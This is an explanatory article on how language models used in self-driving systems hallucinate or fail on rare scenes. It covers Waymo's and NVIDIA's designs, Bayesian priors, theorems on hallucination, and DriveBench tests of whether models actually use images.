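# Hallucination and out-of-distribution failure in language-model driving systems

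## What language models do in driving systems

A self-driving car runs on software that turns sensor readings into a planned path many times a second. Since about 2023, developers have been adding language models to that software, mainly to help with rare road situations. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, in which the robotaxi company Waymo explains the AI behind its cars, gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, with a clear lane beside it.

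When a car is burning in the road, lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can establish that a solid object is in one lane and that the next lane is empty. A planner that uses only free space and lane markings would likely drive past. But the lidar measurements don't show that heat and smoke reach into the empty lane, that the fire may get much worse within seconds, or that fire engines will need the road. A human driver who has never encountered a burning car still knows these things from general knowledge about fire. A language model has learned much of this from text and pictures. In Waymo's example, it gives the driving software a signal to take another route or turn around.

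The same knowledge can also lead the language model to a confident but wrong conclusion. Whether that mistake affects how the vehicle drives depends largely on where the model is placed in the system.

### Basic concepts

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It can describe a street scene or answer a question about it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs a driving action, usually a planned path, which is a list of points where the car should be over the next few seconds. Many VLAs write a few words before or beside the action to explain it, for instance that the car is slowing because a lorry ahead has stopped. This explanation is the reasoning text, which researchers often call chain of thought.

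A rare scene is a road situation, such as a burning car, so uncommon that driving data contain few or no examples of it. Engineers call these situations collectively the long tail. Out-of-distribution is a wider term for input that differs from the training data in a way that makes a model's performance on data similar to its training data a poor guide to how it will handle that input. For example, an ordinary junction in a country with unfamiliar signs is common to the people who live there but may still be out-of-distribution for the model.

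In a language-model driving system, a hallucination is a statement about the scene that the sensor input does not support. For example, the model may write that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb when the street is empty. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on the driving model of the same name, warns that training a model to predict the next word does not force its words to match the image, so the model may cite causes that are not in the scene.

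A model can also miss an object. In an example NVIDIA published from an early version of Alpamayo-R1, the car was approaching a construction site with barriers, but the reasoning text mentioned wet tarmac, smooth traffic and a red car in front, and described the scene as "a straightforward driving scenario".

The remaining form is a wrong inference from objects seen correctly. For example, a model might accurately report that a police officer at a crash site has raised an arm, but conclude that the officer is waving the car through when the gesture means stop. In a milder, real example from NVIDIA, two pedestrians were about to leave the car's path, but an early model's text still had the car waiting for them. A better camera or a cross-check against lidar can expose an invented or missed object, but neither helps much against a wrong inference, because the model has placed every object correctly.

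### Where the language model sits

One option is to run the language model as a slow adviser beside a fast perception system. *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early design of this kind, DriveVLM, in which a VLM proposed a rough path at a low rate and a faster network refined it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains that Waymo uses VLMs to supply "hints" in a similar split because they are strong at high-level reasoning but are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, lack enough spatial awareness. A false hint affects the path when the fast system acts on it. For example, the VLM might mistake steam from a manhole for smoke, and the car would turn around for no reason. If a hint is missing or late, the car drives as though it had no language model, which in the burning-vehicle scene means driving past the fire.

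A language model can also serve as the planner, as in GPT-Driver (2023) and EMMA (2024), where it writes out the car's path as text. Fu and colleagues object that language models are poor at numerical work, and that writing a path word by word yields a single answer where a human driver would see several reasonable ones. In more recent designs, the language model interprets the scene and passes its internal state to a separate network that generates the path. In either design, a wrong conclusion can directly affect the steering unless the developer has added a run-time monitor, a separate check that can reject an output while the car is driving.

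Developers also use large models offline, as teachers whose outputs train a smaller onboard model, as labellers of driving footage, and as critics that grade the driving afterwards. A mistake made offline doesn't affect a car directly, but it can reach the onboard model through the training data. If a teacher regularly misreads hand signals, the models it trains will misread them too, and a critic with the same weakness will grade the result as good driving. This could easily happen in a setup like the one NVIDIA used for *Alpamayo-R1*, where models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote reasoning labels for the training footage and GPT-5 also evaluated the labels. Its evaluations agreed with human ones 92% of the time, which is good, but they will not reveal an error that the labeller and the grader share. Such errors are also especially hard to trace, because the smaller model in the car may not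 produce any text to inspect.

### Waymo's Foundation Model

Waymo uses its language model both as adviser and as teacher. The large model behind its system, the Waymo Foundation Model, works in these steps:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs a list of objects with their properties, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry whatever else the network has learned to extract from the scene. This is the fast part.
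2. A driving VLM works from camera data. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on its own driving data and tasks. This is the slow part, and the source of the signal about the burning vehicle.
3. A world decoder takes in the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, and generates candidate paths for the car.
4. Waymo adapts the model into large teachers and distils them, which means training smaller student models to reproduce what the teachers do. The teachers are too big to run in a vehicle. The onboard system mirrors the structure of the large one.
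5. In the car, a separate validation layer checks every path that the student model proposes.

That last step is the main safeguard against a hallucination affecting how the car moves. Waymo describes it as a check against hard physical constraints and traffic law, which blocks a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Such a check should stop a car from swerving into the next lane's traffic to avoid an invented pedestrian. It is weak against errors about what a scene means, because these can still produce a path that is physically possible, legal and free of collisions. The path past the burning vehicle is all three, so it is much less clear that the check would help there. A needless U-turn on an empty street would get through for the same reason.

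The validation layer, which Waymo calls independent, may not be fully separate from the world decoder, which generates the paths. Waymo lists signals for validating those paths among the decoder's outputs.

A similar worry applies to Waymo's offline critic, which searches driving logs for poor behaviour and helps build the training data meant to correct it. The driver, the simulator and the critic all come from one foundation model. Waymo presents this as a strength, and it is surely efficient. But Waymo also warns that without a discerning critic the driver risks "grading its own homework", and a critic derived from the same model as the driver reduces that risk only partly, at best.

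### ORION and the Alpamayo models

ORION, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, is a research system that uses a language model as its planner. One module compresses the camera images and keeps a memory of the last 16 frames. The language model then answers a series of questions about the scene and outputs a special planning token, a single vector *s* meant to hold all its conclusions. A generative planner draws the path *a* from the distribution *p(a | s)*. During training, the system maps the token and the expert driver's path into a shared space and pulls them together, so that conclusions in words can be compared with movements in metres.

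Fu and colleagues tested ORION closed-loop, meaning that a simulator carries out each plan, which affects what happens next. (An open-loop test only compares the plan with a recording.) ORION succeeded on 54.6% of 220 short simulated routes, almost 20 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The one token matters for hallucination because it is the planner's only information about the scene. If the language model has drawn a wrong conclusion, the planner has no images of its own to check it against.

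Alpamayo-R1 handles each moment of driving as one sequence of camera images, the car's recent motion, reasoning text and path, with each item conditioned on those before it. The backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a VLM that NVIDIA trained for physical tasks. A second network, the action expert, refines random numbers in a few steps into accelerations and curvatures. Standard equations of motion convert these into a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. The action expert uses the backbone's internal state for both the images and the text. If the text contains a false sentence, the images can therefore still influence the path, but nobody can tell from the design alone which will have more influence.

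NVIDIA trained the model to produce paths first, then to write reasoning text, using 700,000 labelled video segments. In older datasets, labellers often saw the whole clip and attributed the driver's decision to events that came after it, which teaches a model to cite causes that are not yet visible. NVIDIA had its labellers name only causes from the two seconds before the decision.

The last training stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that when NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning text, as graded by another model, the grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But reasoning-action agreement, the share of cases in which the path matches the action stated in the text, fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85. A further reward for safety cut close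 encounters with other road users from 6.2% to 3.7%, but agreement slipped to 0.83, so the fully trained model still failed the agreement check about one time in six.

NVIDIA later renamed the model Alpamayo 1 and followed it with two more. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, combines a 32-billion-parameter backbone with a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), it was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million reasoning texts. The card also states that anyone who builds the model into a larger system must test it further before deployment. The figures below come from NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the family. Path error is the average distance in metres between the model's path and the human driver's, for the best of the model's six attempts.

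| Model | Parameters | Path error, hard recorded scenes | Closed-loop score | Reasoning score, out-of-distribution scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 | not given |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.414 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.433 |

Most of the improvement came with version 1.5, which NVIDIA lists as having a newer backbone and reinforcement learning. More than tripling the model's size after that reduced the path error by half a centimetre, and the error margins on the two closed-loop scores overlap.

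As late as August 2026, NVIDIA described all these models as cloud-side teachers that carmakers would distil into models small enough for a vehicle. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model designed to run in the car, followed in November. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a path. A car at 50 km/h travels between two and three metres in that time. To save time, the model writes reasoning text only when needed. This is sensible because the text took up 70 of the 99 milliseconds in Alpamayo-R1, but it adds another way to fail, since the model may skip reasoning in a rare scene that looks routine.

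### The case for using them

Developers argue for language models because the older method, training a network to imitate recorded driving, needs examples, and long-tail situations have hardly any. Collecting more ordinary driving helps less and less. When NVIDIA trained a small model on 500,000 video segments, its path error was 0.880 m, and with two million segments it was 0.874 m (the number of training steps was held fixed, which may have limited the gain from the larger set). Nobody will ever record burning vehicles in enough positions and circumstances. But the knowledge a driver needs in such situations already exists outside driving data, and a language model is the only component with broad access to it. NVIDIA argues that the car has to detect objects, predict their motion, and also work out cause and effect in a way that developers can inspect.

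NVIDIA also argues that reasoning text, read alongside the path, lets engineers diagnose whether perception, reasoning or action generation failed. When a conventional end-to-end network drives into a closed lane, they have little to examine besides the path. The text also allows training to reward more than closeness to a human's path. Both uses assume that the text reflects how the model arrived at the path, and the agreement figures are a reason to be careful about that assumption. Agreement between the text and the path is necessary for the assumption to hold, but doesn't prove it.

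The best evidence that reasoning improves the driving comes from *Alpamayo-R1*, which compares models that NVIDIA trained to produce different outputs. On ordinary recorded scenes, the model that produced reasoning text had a path error 4.8% lower than a model that produced only paths. On hard scenes, its error was 12% lower (0.868 m compared with 0.994 m). The developers' argument predicts this larger gain on harder scenes. However, a model that named its manoeuvres in a few words ("steer left", "gentle decelerate") without giving causes achieved about half of the gain.

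Closed-loop tests gave weaker evidence of the same effect. In 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, reasoning reduced the share in which the car left the road from 17% (± 3) to 11% (± 2), and the share with a close encounter from 4% (± 3) to 3% (± 2). The second change, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction, is a difference of about one scene. The average distance between these events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km, but when NVIDIA excluded close encounters that were not the car's fault, the two models were nearly level, at 0.86 and 0.87 km. The other traffic in these simulations followed its recorded course and did not react to the car. NVIDIA also drove the model on city streets without human intervention, but its example is a traffic-light junction, which is not a rare scene.

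On NVIDIA's own benchmark of reasoning about out-of-distribution scenes, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, while NVIDIA's specialised Alpamayo 2 Super, trained on 115,000 hours of driving video, scored 0.433. This supports the claim that general knowledge is what counts when a scene is unfamiliar. However, the benchmark grades explanations and doesn't test whether a model can plan a path for the car.

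## Why common sense can mislead on a rare scene

General knowledge consists largely of expectations about what is usually true. For example, lanes are usually open, and cones on the verge usually mean a crew has finished work. These expectations help a language model interpret an unclear but ordinary scene, but they make the correct interpretation seem less likely when the scene is an exception. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large this effect can be.

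### When expectation outweighs the evidence

Suppose that a lane is open 9,999 times in 10,000. Before the model looks at the road, the odds that the lane is closed are 1 to 9,999. This starting belief is the prior. The camera then shows traffic cones, and a view like this is 100 times likelier if the lane is closed than if it is open. That second number, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

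odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

The odds of a closure become 100 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. The cones have made a closure about 100 times more probable, but "open" is still far more likely.

Suppose 1,000 of ten million lanes are closed. Every closed lane has cones, and so does one open lane in 100, because a crew left some behind or put them around a parked van. The car then meets cones at 1,000 closed lanes and 99,990 open ones, so about 1% of the lanes with cones are closed. A model that gives "closed" a probability of 1% each time it sees cones is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But if it has to choose one answer, it will choose "open" every time and be wrong about all 1,000 closed lanes. Its accuracy over the ten million lanes will still be 99.99%.

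| Share of lanes closed | How much likelier the view is if the lane is closed | Resulting probability of "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 times | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 times | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 50% |

The last row is a simple out-of-distribution case. In a district where roadworks have closed one lane in 100, the same cones should raise the probability that the lane is closed to 50%. A model trained elsewhere would still put it at 1%, so it would be badly calibrated in that district.

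Evidence as strong as 100,000 to 1 is quite possible on a real road. A line of cones across the lane is much stronger evidence of a closure than cones somewhere in view, because it is much rarer on open lanes. But the language model gets only weak evidence if the vision component reports little more than "cones ahead". Separate clues can also combine into strong evidence. Cones at 100 to 1, an arrow board at 100 to 1 and workers at 10 to 1 multiply to 100,000 to 1, as long as the clues occur independently of each other on open lanes and on closed ones. Often they don't, since a crew that forgets its cones may well forget its arrow board too.

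### Slowing down at 1%

However, a car can slow down for a 1% chance that the lane is closed, even though the lane is probably open. If *p* is the probability that the lane is closed, *C* the harm of driving into a closed lane and *c* the harm of slowing unnecessarily, then slowing is better when *p* × *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. At 1%, that means *C* must be more than about 100 times *c*. Hitting a road worker is surely more than 100 times as bad as losing a few seconds, so the car should slow.

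This is a good reply, and it means that a strong prior needn't cause a crash, provided the 1% reaches the part of the system that plans the path. If the model passes on only the sentence "the lane is open", the 1% is lost. The probability also has to be roughly right, because a car that also slowed at 0.01% would slow at every lane, with or without cones. Even at 1%, the car in the example slows unnecessarily about 100 times for each closed lane it catches. That is tolerable if the car only lifts off the accelerator, but much less so if it stops on a motorway.

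### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

Nobody programs Bayes' rule into a VLM, so the example may not describe what a VLM does. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested four small open models on 2,765 questions. Each question paired an image supporting one answer with a text passage supporting another, such as a photograph of a blue sky with a description of a grey one. The researchers blurred the images in steps and replaced more and more of the words in the passages at random.

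They first measured how far each model leaned towards one answer with neither source, with the passage alone and with the image alone. From these they predicted how it would lean when it had both:

*s* = *β*<sub>T</sub>*e*<sub>T</sub> + *β*<sub>V</sub>*e*<sub>V</sub> + *π*<sub>0</sub>

Every quantity here except the two weights is a logarithm of odds or of a likelihood ratio, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying odds and ratios. The prior is *π*<sub>0</sub>, the evidence from text and image is *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub>, and the weights *β* account for a model overweighting or underweighting either source. For an ideal observer, both weights are 1.

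The formula accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth, on combinations of blur and scrambled text that the researchers had not used to fit it. A rule that always follows the more confident source accounted for only 45 to 61%. So these models do seem to blend expectation and evidence, with a bias that differs between models. The questions were about documents and photographs, and none involved driving.

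Blurring an image moved the answers towards the passage. With scanned documents, a slight blur was enough to switch one model from the image's answer to the text's. When driving at night, in rain or at a distance, a poor image brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the decision depends more on the prior. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026) derives the limiting case, in which the model's answer approaches its language prior as the visual signal fades into noise. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines that prior as the probability the model gives each answer from the text alone.

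Models can also fall well short of the ideal observer. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, measured how six VLMs and two robot-control models weigh conflicting clues. The models shifted towards the more reliable clue, but only 11 to 82% as strongly as they should have. One type of robot model followed its written instruction in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but when the layout of the scene also identified the task, it followed a conflicting instruction in 0% of trials, apparently because it could learn its training tasks without using the instruction. Driving data may have a similar effect, because lane markings predict a human driver's path so well that learning what cones mean would hardly improve a model's average score.

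*FADE* (2026), a small study of a model's internals, suggests that an expectation can override an image that the model has read correctly. It examined 40 correct answers and 10 hallucinated ones. In the hallucinated answers, the attention layers, which gather information from the image, still pushed the model towards the correct answer on average. The feed-forward layers, which *FADE* identifies as the source of language priors, pushed harder the other way. Ten cases are very few, and *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) warns that nobody can cleanly separate a VLM's internal state into prior and evidence. If the finding holds up, a better camera would not have prevented those ten errors.

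### Facts that appear once in training

The closed lane is a rare example of something the training data covers. A model may also face things its training data never covered. For text, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* about how often a model will then make something up. They consider arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model trained to predict text learns to predict them. When it generates text, it produces new ones, nearly all of which are false.

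How many depends on how much of this kind of information was missing from the training data. It seems impossible to measure what is missing, but the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, does so from the data alone:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 30 species appear only once in the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 3%. This is because any of the 1,000 birds could equally well have come last, and 30 of them would then have been new, since no other bird in the list shares their species.

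The theorem of Kalai and Vempala holds under these conditions:

- The training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world. They contain only true statements, with at most one arbitrary fact each.
- There are many more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- Once training is over, nothing marks out some unseen statements as likelier to be true than others.
- The model is calibrated as a generator, so that the statements it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. (This differs from calibration in the lane example, which was about confidence in an answer.)

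If *M* is the Good–Turing estimate and *n* the number of training documents, then with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

This is because a calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in the real world, which is roughly *M*. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate no higher than *M*, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general.

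The third term can be large. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so the term is 0.82 and the guarantee is uninformative unless nearly every birthday appears only once. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the theorem with weaker assumptions also becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger version that also covers prompts and allows the model to answer "I don't know". The corresponding term in the new bound is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, or about half a percentage point for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in a training set of a billion examples appear once, a calibrated model will get at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

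Neither result means that hallucination is inevitable. Both apply to base models, which are trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer only what it can from a fixed database and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense and would be of little use in conversation.

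### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model therefore loses no points by guessing, however unsure it is, and may gain one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading.

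*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. One of them, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. The other, GPT-5-mini, made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

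Their remedy is to penalise errors and to tell the model the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*, then answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

A penalty of 3 sets the confidence threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. For the closed lane, a penalty of just over 100 would be enough to stop a model from answering "open" at 99% confidence. This calculation, like the one for slowing at 1%, weighs the harm of an error against the drawbacks of caution.

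Stating the penalty helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. Kalai and colleagues tried it on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models abstained more often as the penalties rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The argument about grading also applies to driving models, perhaps more directly than the theorem does. A planner usually has to output a path, and the common tests of planned paths have no equivalent of "I don't know". The path error that NVIDIA reports for its Alpamayo models counts only the best of six attempts, so a model can gain from including a risky guess and loses nothing if that guess would have led into a barrier. Closed-loop tests are better because a bad path leads to a simulated crash, but if most of the scenes are routine, they will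 still favour a model that always predicts the routine.

### How far the theorems carry over to the road

The theorems are about arbitrary facts, but much of what a driver needs to know on a rare road is not arbitrary. A burning lorry on a bridge may be new as a combination, but fire, lorries and bridges are all familiar, and a model can work out from them that it should keep away. Kalai and Vempala exempt this kind of knowledge, finding no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about "systematic" facts, which follow from rules, as in simple arithmetic. They also remark that a model would hallucinate less about what people had for lunch if people ate more predictably, and most road users are fairly predictable.

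They also exempt errors that a model could check against a source in front of it. Their source is a document that the model has to summarise or translate. If the model can detect a mistake by comparing its output with the document, it can discard that output, so the mistake isn't statistically inevitable. For a driving model the source is the sensor input, so the exemption should cover invented objects and many missed ones, at least when the image is clear. It doesn't obviously cover a wrong inference, because comparing "the officer is waving us through" with the picture takes the same understanding that failed.

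The birthday result can't show that a VLM must misjudge some share of closed lanes, because the theorems need many wrong answers for each right one, and a lane is either open or closed. With only one wrong answer, the correction term in the 2025 theorem equals 2, and the bound falls below zero. The result fits better where a scene depends on something nobody could deduce, such as a local custom about what flashing headlights mean, if the custom appears at most once in the training data.

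The Good–Turing estimate carries over to driving more easily than the theorem, because it needs only independent observations sorted into kinds. Researchers can apply it to fleet data to estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of scene. That is not the same as the chance of failure, because a model that reasons well will handle some new scenes correctly.

Kalai and colleagues discuss two other sources of error that seem closer to what happens in a rare road scene. One is a model that represents the problem badly. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks ("D", "EEP", "SEE", "K") rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. This supports the developers' case for reasoning text, since R1 got a hard question right by breaking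 it into easy parts. But the letter D had surely appeared often enough in V3's training data, so familiar parts don't guarantee a correct answer. A driving model that compresses its images may lose the angle of an officer's arm in much the same way.

The other source is distribution shift, where the question differs from those in training. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which some models may answer wrongly. The familiar expectation that lead is heavy could easily override the actual wording. A closed lane that looks almost like an open one poses the same kind of problem. They give no formula for how often this happens, so estimating it for driving requires experiments, including ones where images contradict expectation.

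### When the first sentence is wrong

Reasoning text can make a wrong expectation harder to undo. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it:

*P*(whole text) = *P*(first token) × *P*(second token, given the first) × *P*(third token, given the first two) × …

In a VLM, the probability of each word depends on the image as well as the preceding words. Once the model has written "The lane ahead is open", that sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows. A model that always picks the most likely words will write it at every one of the 1,000 closed lanes. The text omits the 1% chance that the lane is closed, and the model writes the next sentence, perhaps about keeping a steady speed, as if the lane were known to be open.

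In terms of Bayes' rule, the model may treat its own sentence as new evidence, although the sentence contains nothing that wasn't already in the image and the prior. If the sentence counts as 100 to 1 in favour of "open", it exactly cancels the evidence from the cones, and the probability of a closure drops back to 1 in 10,000. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* describes a similar effect when somebody else puts misleading text in the prompt. If the visual signal is weak, it can't counteract the expectation that the text creates. The model's own false sentence enters its input in the same way. The strength of the effect will differ from model to model and can't be derived from this argument.

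A model could in principle correct itself a sentence later, but Kalai and Vempala observe that an ending like "actually never mind, I have no idea" is improbable if the training text has no such retractions. Edited text contains few of them, and short explanations of driving decisions probably contain even fewer. Longer reasoning, like DeepSeek-R1's, leaves more room to check an earlier step, but driving leaves little time for it.

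Kalai and Vempala don't attribute hallucination to the word-by-word method itself. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be expressed as a series of next-word predictions, so a perfect predictor would lose nothing by writing one word at a time. But they allow that a real model, with limited computation, may begin a plausible sentence that has no true ending. If this happens in a driving system, the damage depends on what the planner receives. ORION's planner would have only the wrong conclusion, while Alpamayo-R1's action expert could still respond to the cones.

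### Relying on language where the data is thinnest

In their August 2026 survey of driving VLAs, *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su describe a paradox in which the component that is supposed to cope with unfamiliar situations "sits precisely where alignment data is thinnest". By alignment data they appear to mean examples that connect language to what the car sees and does.

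Even if the knowledge comes from outside driving data, as developers would reply, the model still has to recognise a fire from a moving car at night, connect it with what it learned from text, and turn the conclusion into a path. It has had little training in those steps on the scenes where it needs them. Guo and Su argue for their paradox without measuring how large the problem is, but they cite other researchers' observation that driving VLAs still fail in unstructured corner cases.

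Many systems also run the language model only when a scene seems to need it, much as Alpamayo 2 Edge does with its reasoning text. DualDriveVLA, one of the designs in the survey, runs it in about 15% of scenarios and matches the accuracy of a system that always runs it. In some designs, a small network classifies scenes as routine or complex, and in others, the language model runs when the fast planner's confidence is low. As Guo and Su point out, both methods are guesses about whether the scene lies outside what the fast planner has learned, and developers have not tested these guesses against any measure of unfamiliarity.

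The prior can therefore cause errors at two stages. A closed lane that looks nearly normal may never reach the language model, because the sorting network is also biased towards normal scenes. If it does reach the language model, that model may classify it as open. Suppose the sorting step catches 90% of such lanes and the language model gets 80% of those right. The system then recognises 72%, plus any others that the fast planner handles correctly. The missed lanes would barely change an average over ordinary driving. Guo and Su give the example of AdaThinkDrive, which cut computing time by 14% by skipping its reasoning in easy scenes. Its developers did not examine what happens when the system wrongly classifies a scene as easy.

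Guo and Su also argue that training on language introduces hallucination "by design", because it rewards text that fits the model's linguistic expectations over text that fits the scene. This may be too sweeping, since training on a label that correctly describes the footage rewards both. The argument is fair when labels are generic or a grader checks only whether an explanation sounds sensible. Developers have tried remedies such as rewarding reasoning based on the driving that results, tying statements about the scene to its measured geometry, and filtering the model's text before it reaches the controls. Guo and Su conclude that nobody can yet tell which works best, because the studies don't use a common measure of hallucination.

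## Tests of whether answers depend on the image

A correct answer about an ordinary scene is weak evidence that a model used the image, because a model that always answers that the lane is open will nearly always be right. Researchers test whether a model uses the image by changing its input and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

| Control | What a model that uses the image should do | Another explanation if it doesn't |
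|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Decline to answer, or do no better than guessing | The wording of the question gave the answer away |
| Degrade the image, for example with fog or blur | Make more errors, or report that it can't see | The object was still clear enough to recognise |
| Change one thing in the image | Change its answer only if the change matters | The edited picture was unclear |
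| Negate the question | Switch between yes and no | The model misread the word "not" |

Each control compares at least two answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models that answer as if they had used an image, explains that a single output can't reveal the problem, because an answer based on expectation may read like one based on the image.

### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applied the first two controls to 12 VLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two models already fine-tuned for driving. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 17 settings. One uses clean images, 15 use images corrupted by problems such as bad weather, water on the lens, a failed camera, motion blur or transmission errors, and the last replaces every image with a black one.

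DriveBench has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question–answer pairs, but all of them come from 200 moments of driving in an older dataset, DriveLM. The core is 1,261 questions on four tasks: perception (such as whether a vehicle is turning), prediction of what others will do, planning, and behaviour (here, the car's own steering and speed). GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100. The table lists the scores with clean, corrupted and black images, in that order.

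| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 / 35 / 36 | 51 / 50 / 49 | 76 / 75 / 73 | 45 / 44 / 50 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30 / 27 / 18 | 49 / 43 / 6 | 61 / 63 / 53 | 51 / 50 / 39 |
| DriveLM (driving model) | 17 / 16 / 9 | 44 / 40 / 5 | 69 / 68 / 65 | 43 / 40 / 28 |
| Dolphins (driving model) | 10 / 11 / 11 | 33 / 30 / 40 | 53 / 54 / 61 | 9 / 8 / 12 |

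Corruption barely lowered most of these scores, which might look like robustness. But GPT-4o also kept more than 95% of its prediction and planning scores with nothing to see, and Dolphins did better on all four tasks with black images than with clean ones. Corruption affected people much more. On a sample of the multiple-choice questions, their graded score fell from 48 to 38 for perception and from 70 to 54 for behaviour. (The grading rewards written explanations, which people didn't give, so only the size of the fall is comparable with the models.)

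Accuracy results on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions are more mixed. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. People got 93.3% right with clean images.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
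| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of these seven models lost almost no accuracy without the image, and three lost a great deal. Two scored below chance, perhaps because they often declined to answer. The behaviour questions are less informative because they have four options and the same models scored only 23 to 36.5% on them with clean images, so there was little accuracy to lose.

The questions also contain clues to their answers. Many identify an object by its camera and its position in the picture, and Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL 7B could use those coordinates to guess how the object was moving. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that a model gave the same answers with and without the images. But Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o could interpret correctly from a single frame. That selection should have helped GPT-4o when it had the images, yet it did no better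 with them than without.

The models could partly detect the corruption. When the question mentioned it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 to 14 percentage points in 14 of the 15 corrupted settings, and several models began to reply that they couldn't tell, which they rarely did unprompted. LLaVA-1.5 could often name the type of weather or blur when asked, but still answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed. As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a system that uses the model's ability to recognise corruption and calls on external tools to improve its perception.

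### How the data and the scoring hide the problem

In DriveLM, about 78.6% of the behaviour answers are "going straight". Suppose one model always gives that answer, while another uses the image and recognises 90% of the straight cases and 40% of the rest. The first scores 78.6% and the second 79.3%, so the test hardly distinguishes them. If the four options were equally common, the scores would be 25% and 52.5%. Training on the skewed data also rewards always answering "going straight". Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions for DriveBench, which probably helps explain why the models did so poorly on its behaviour questions.

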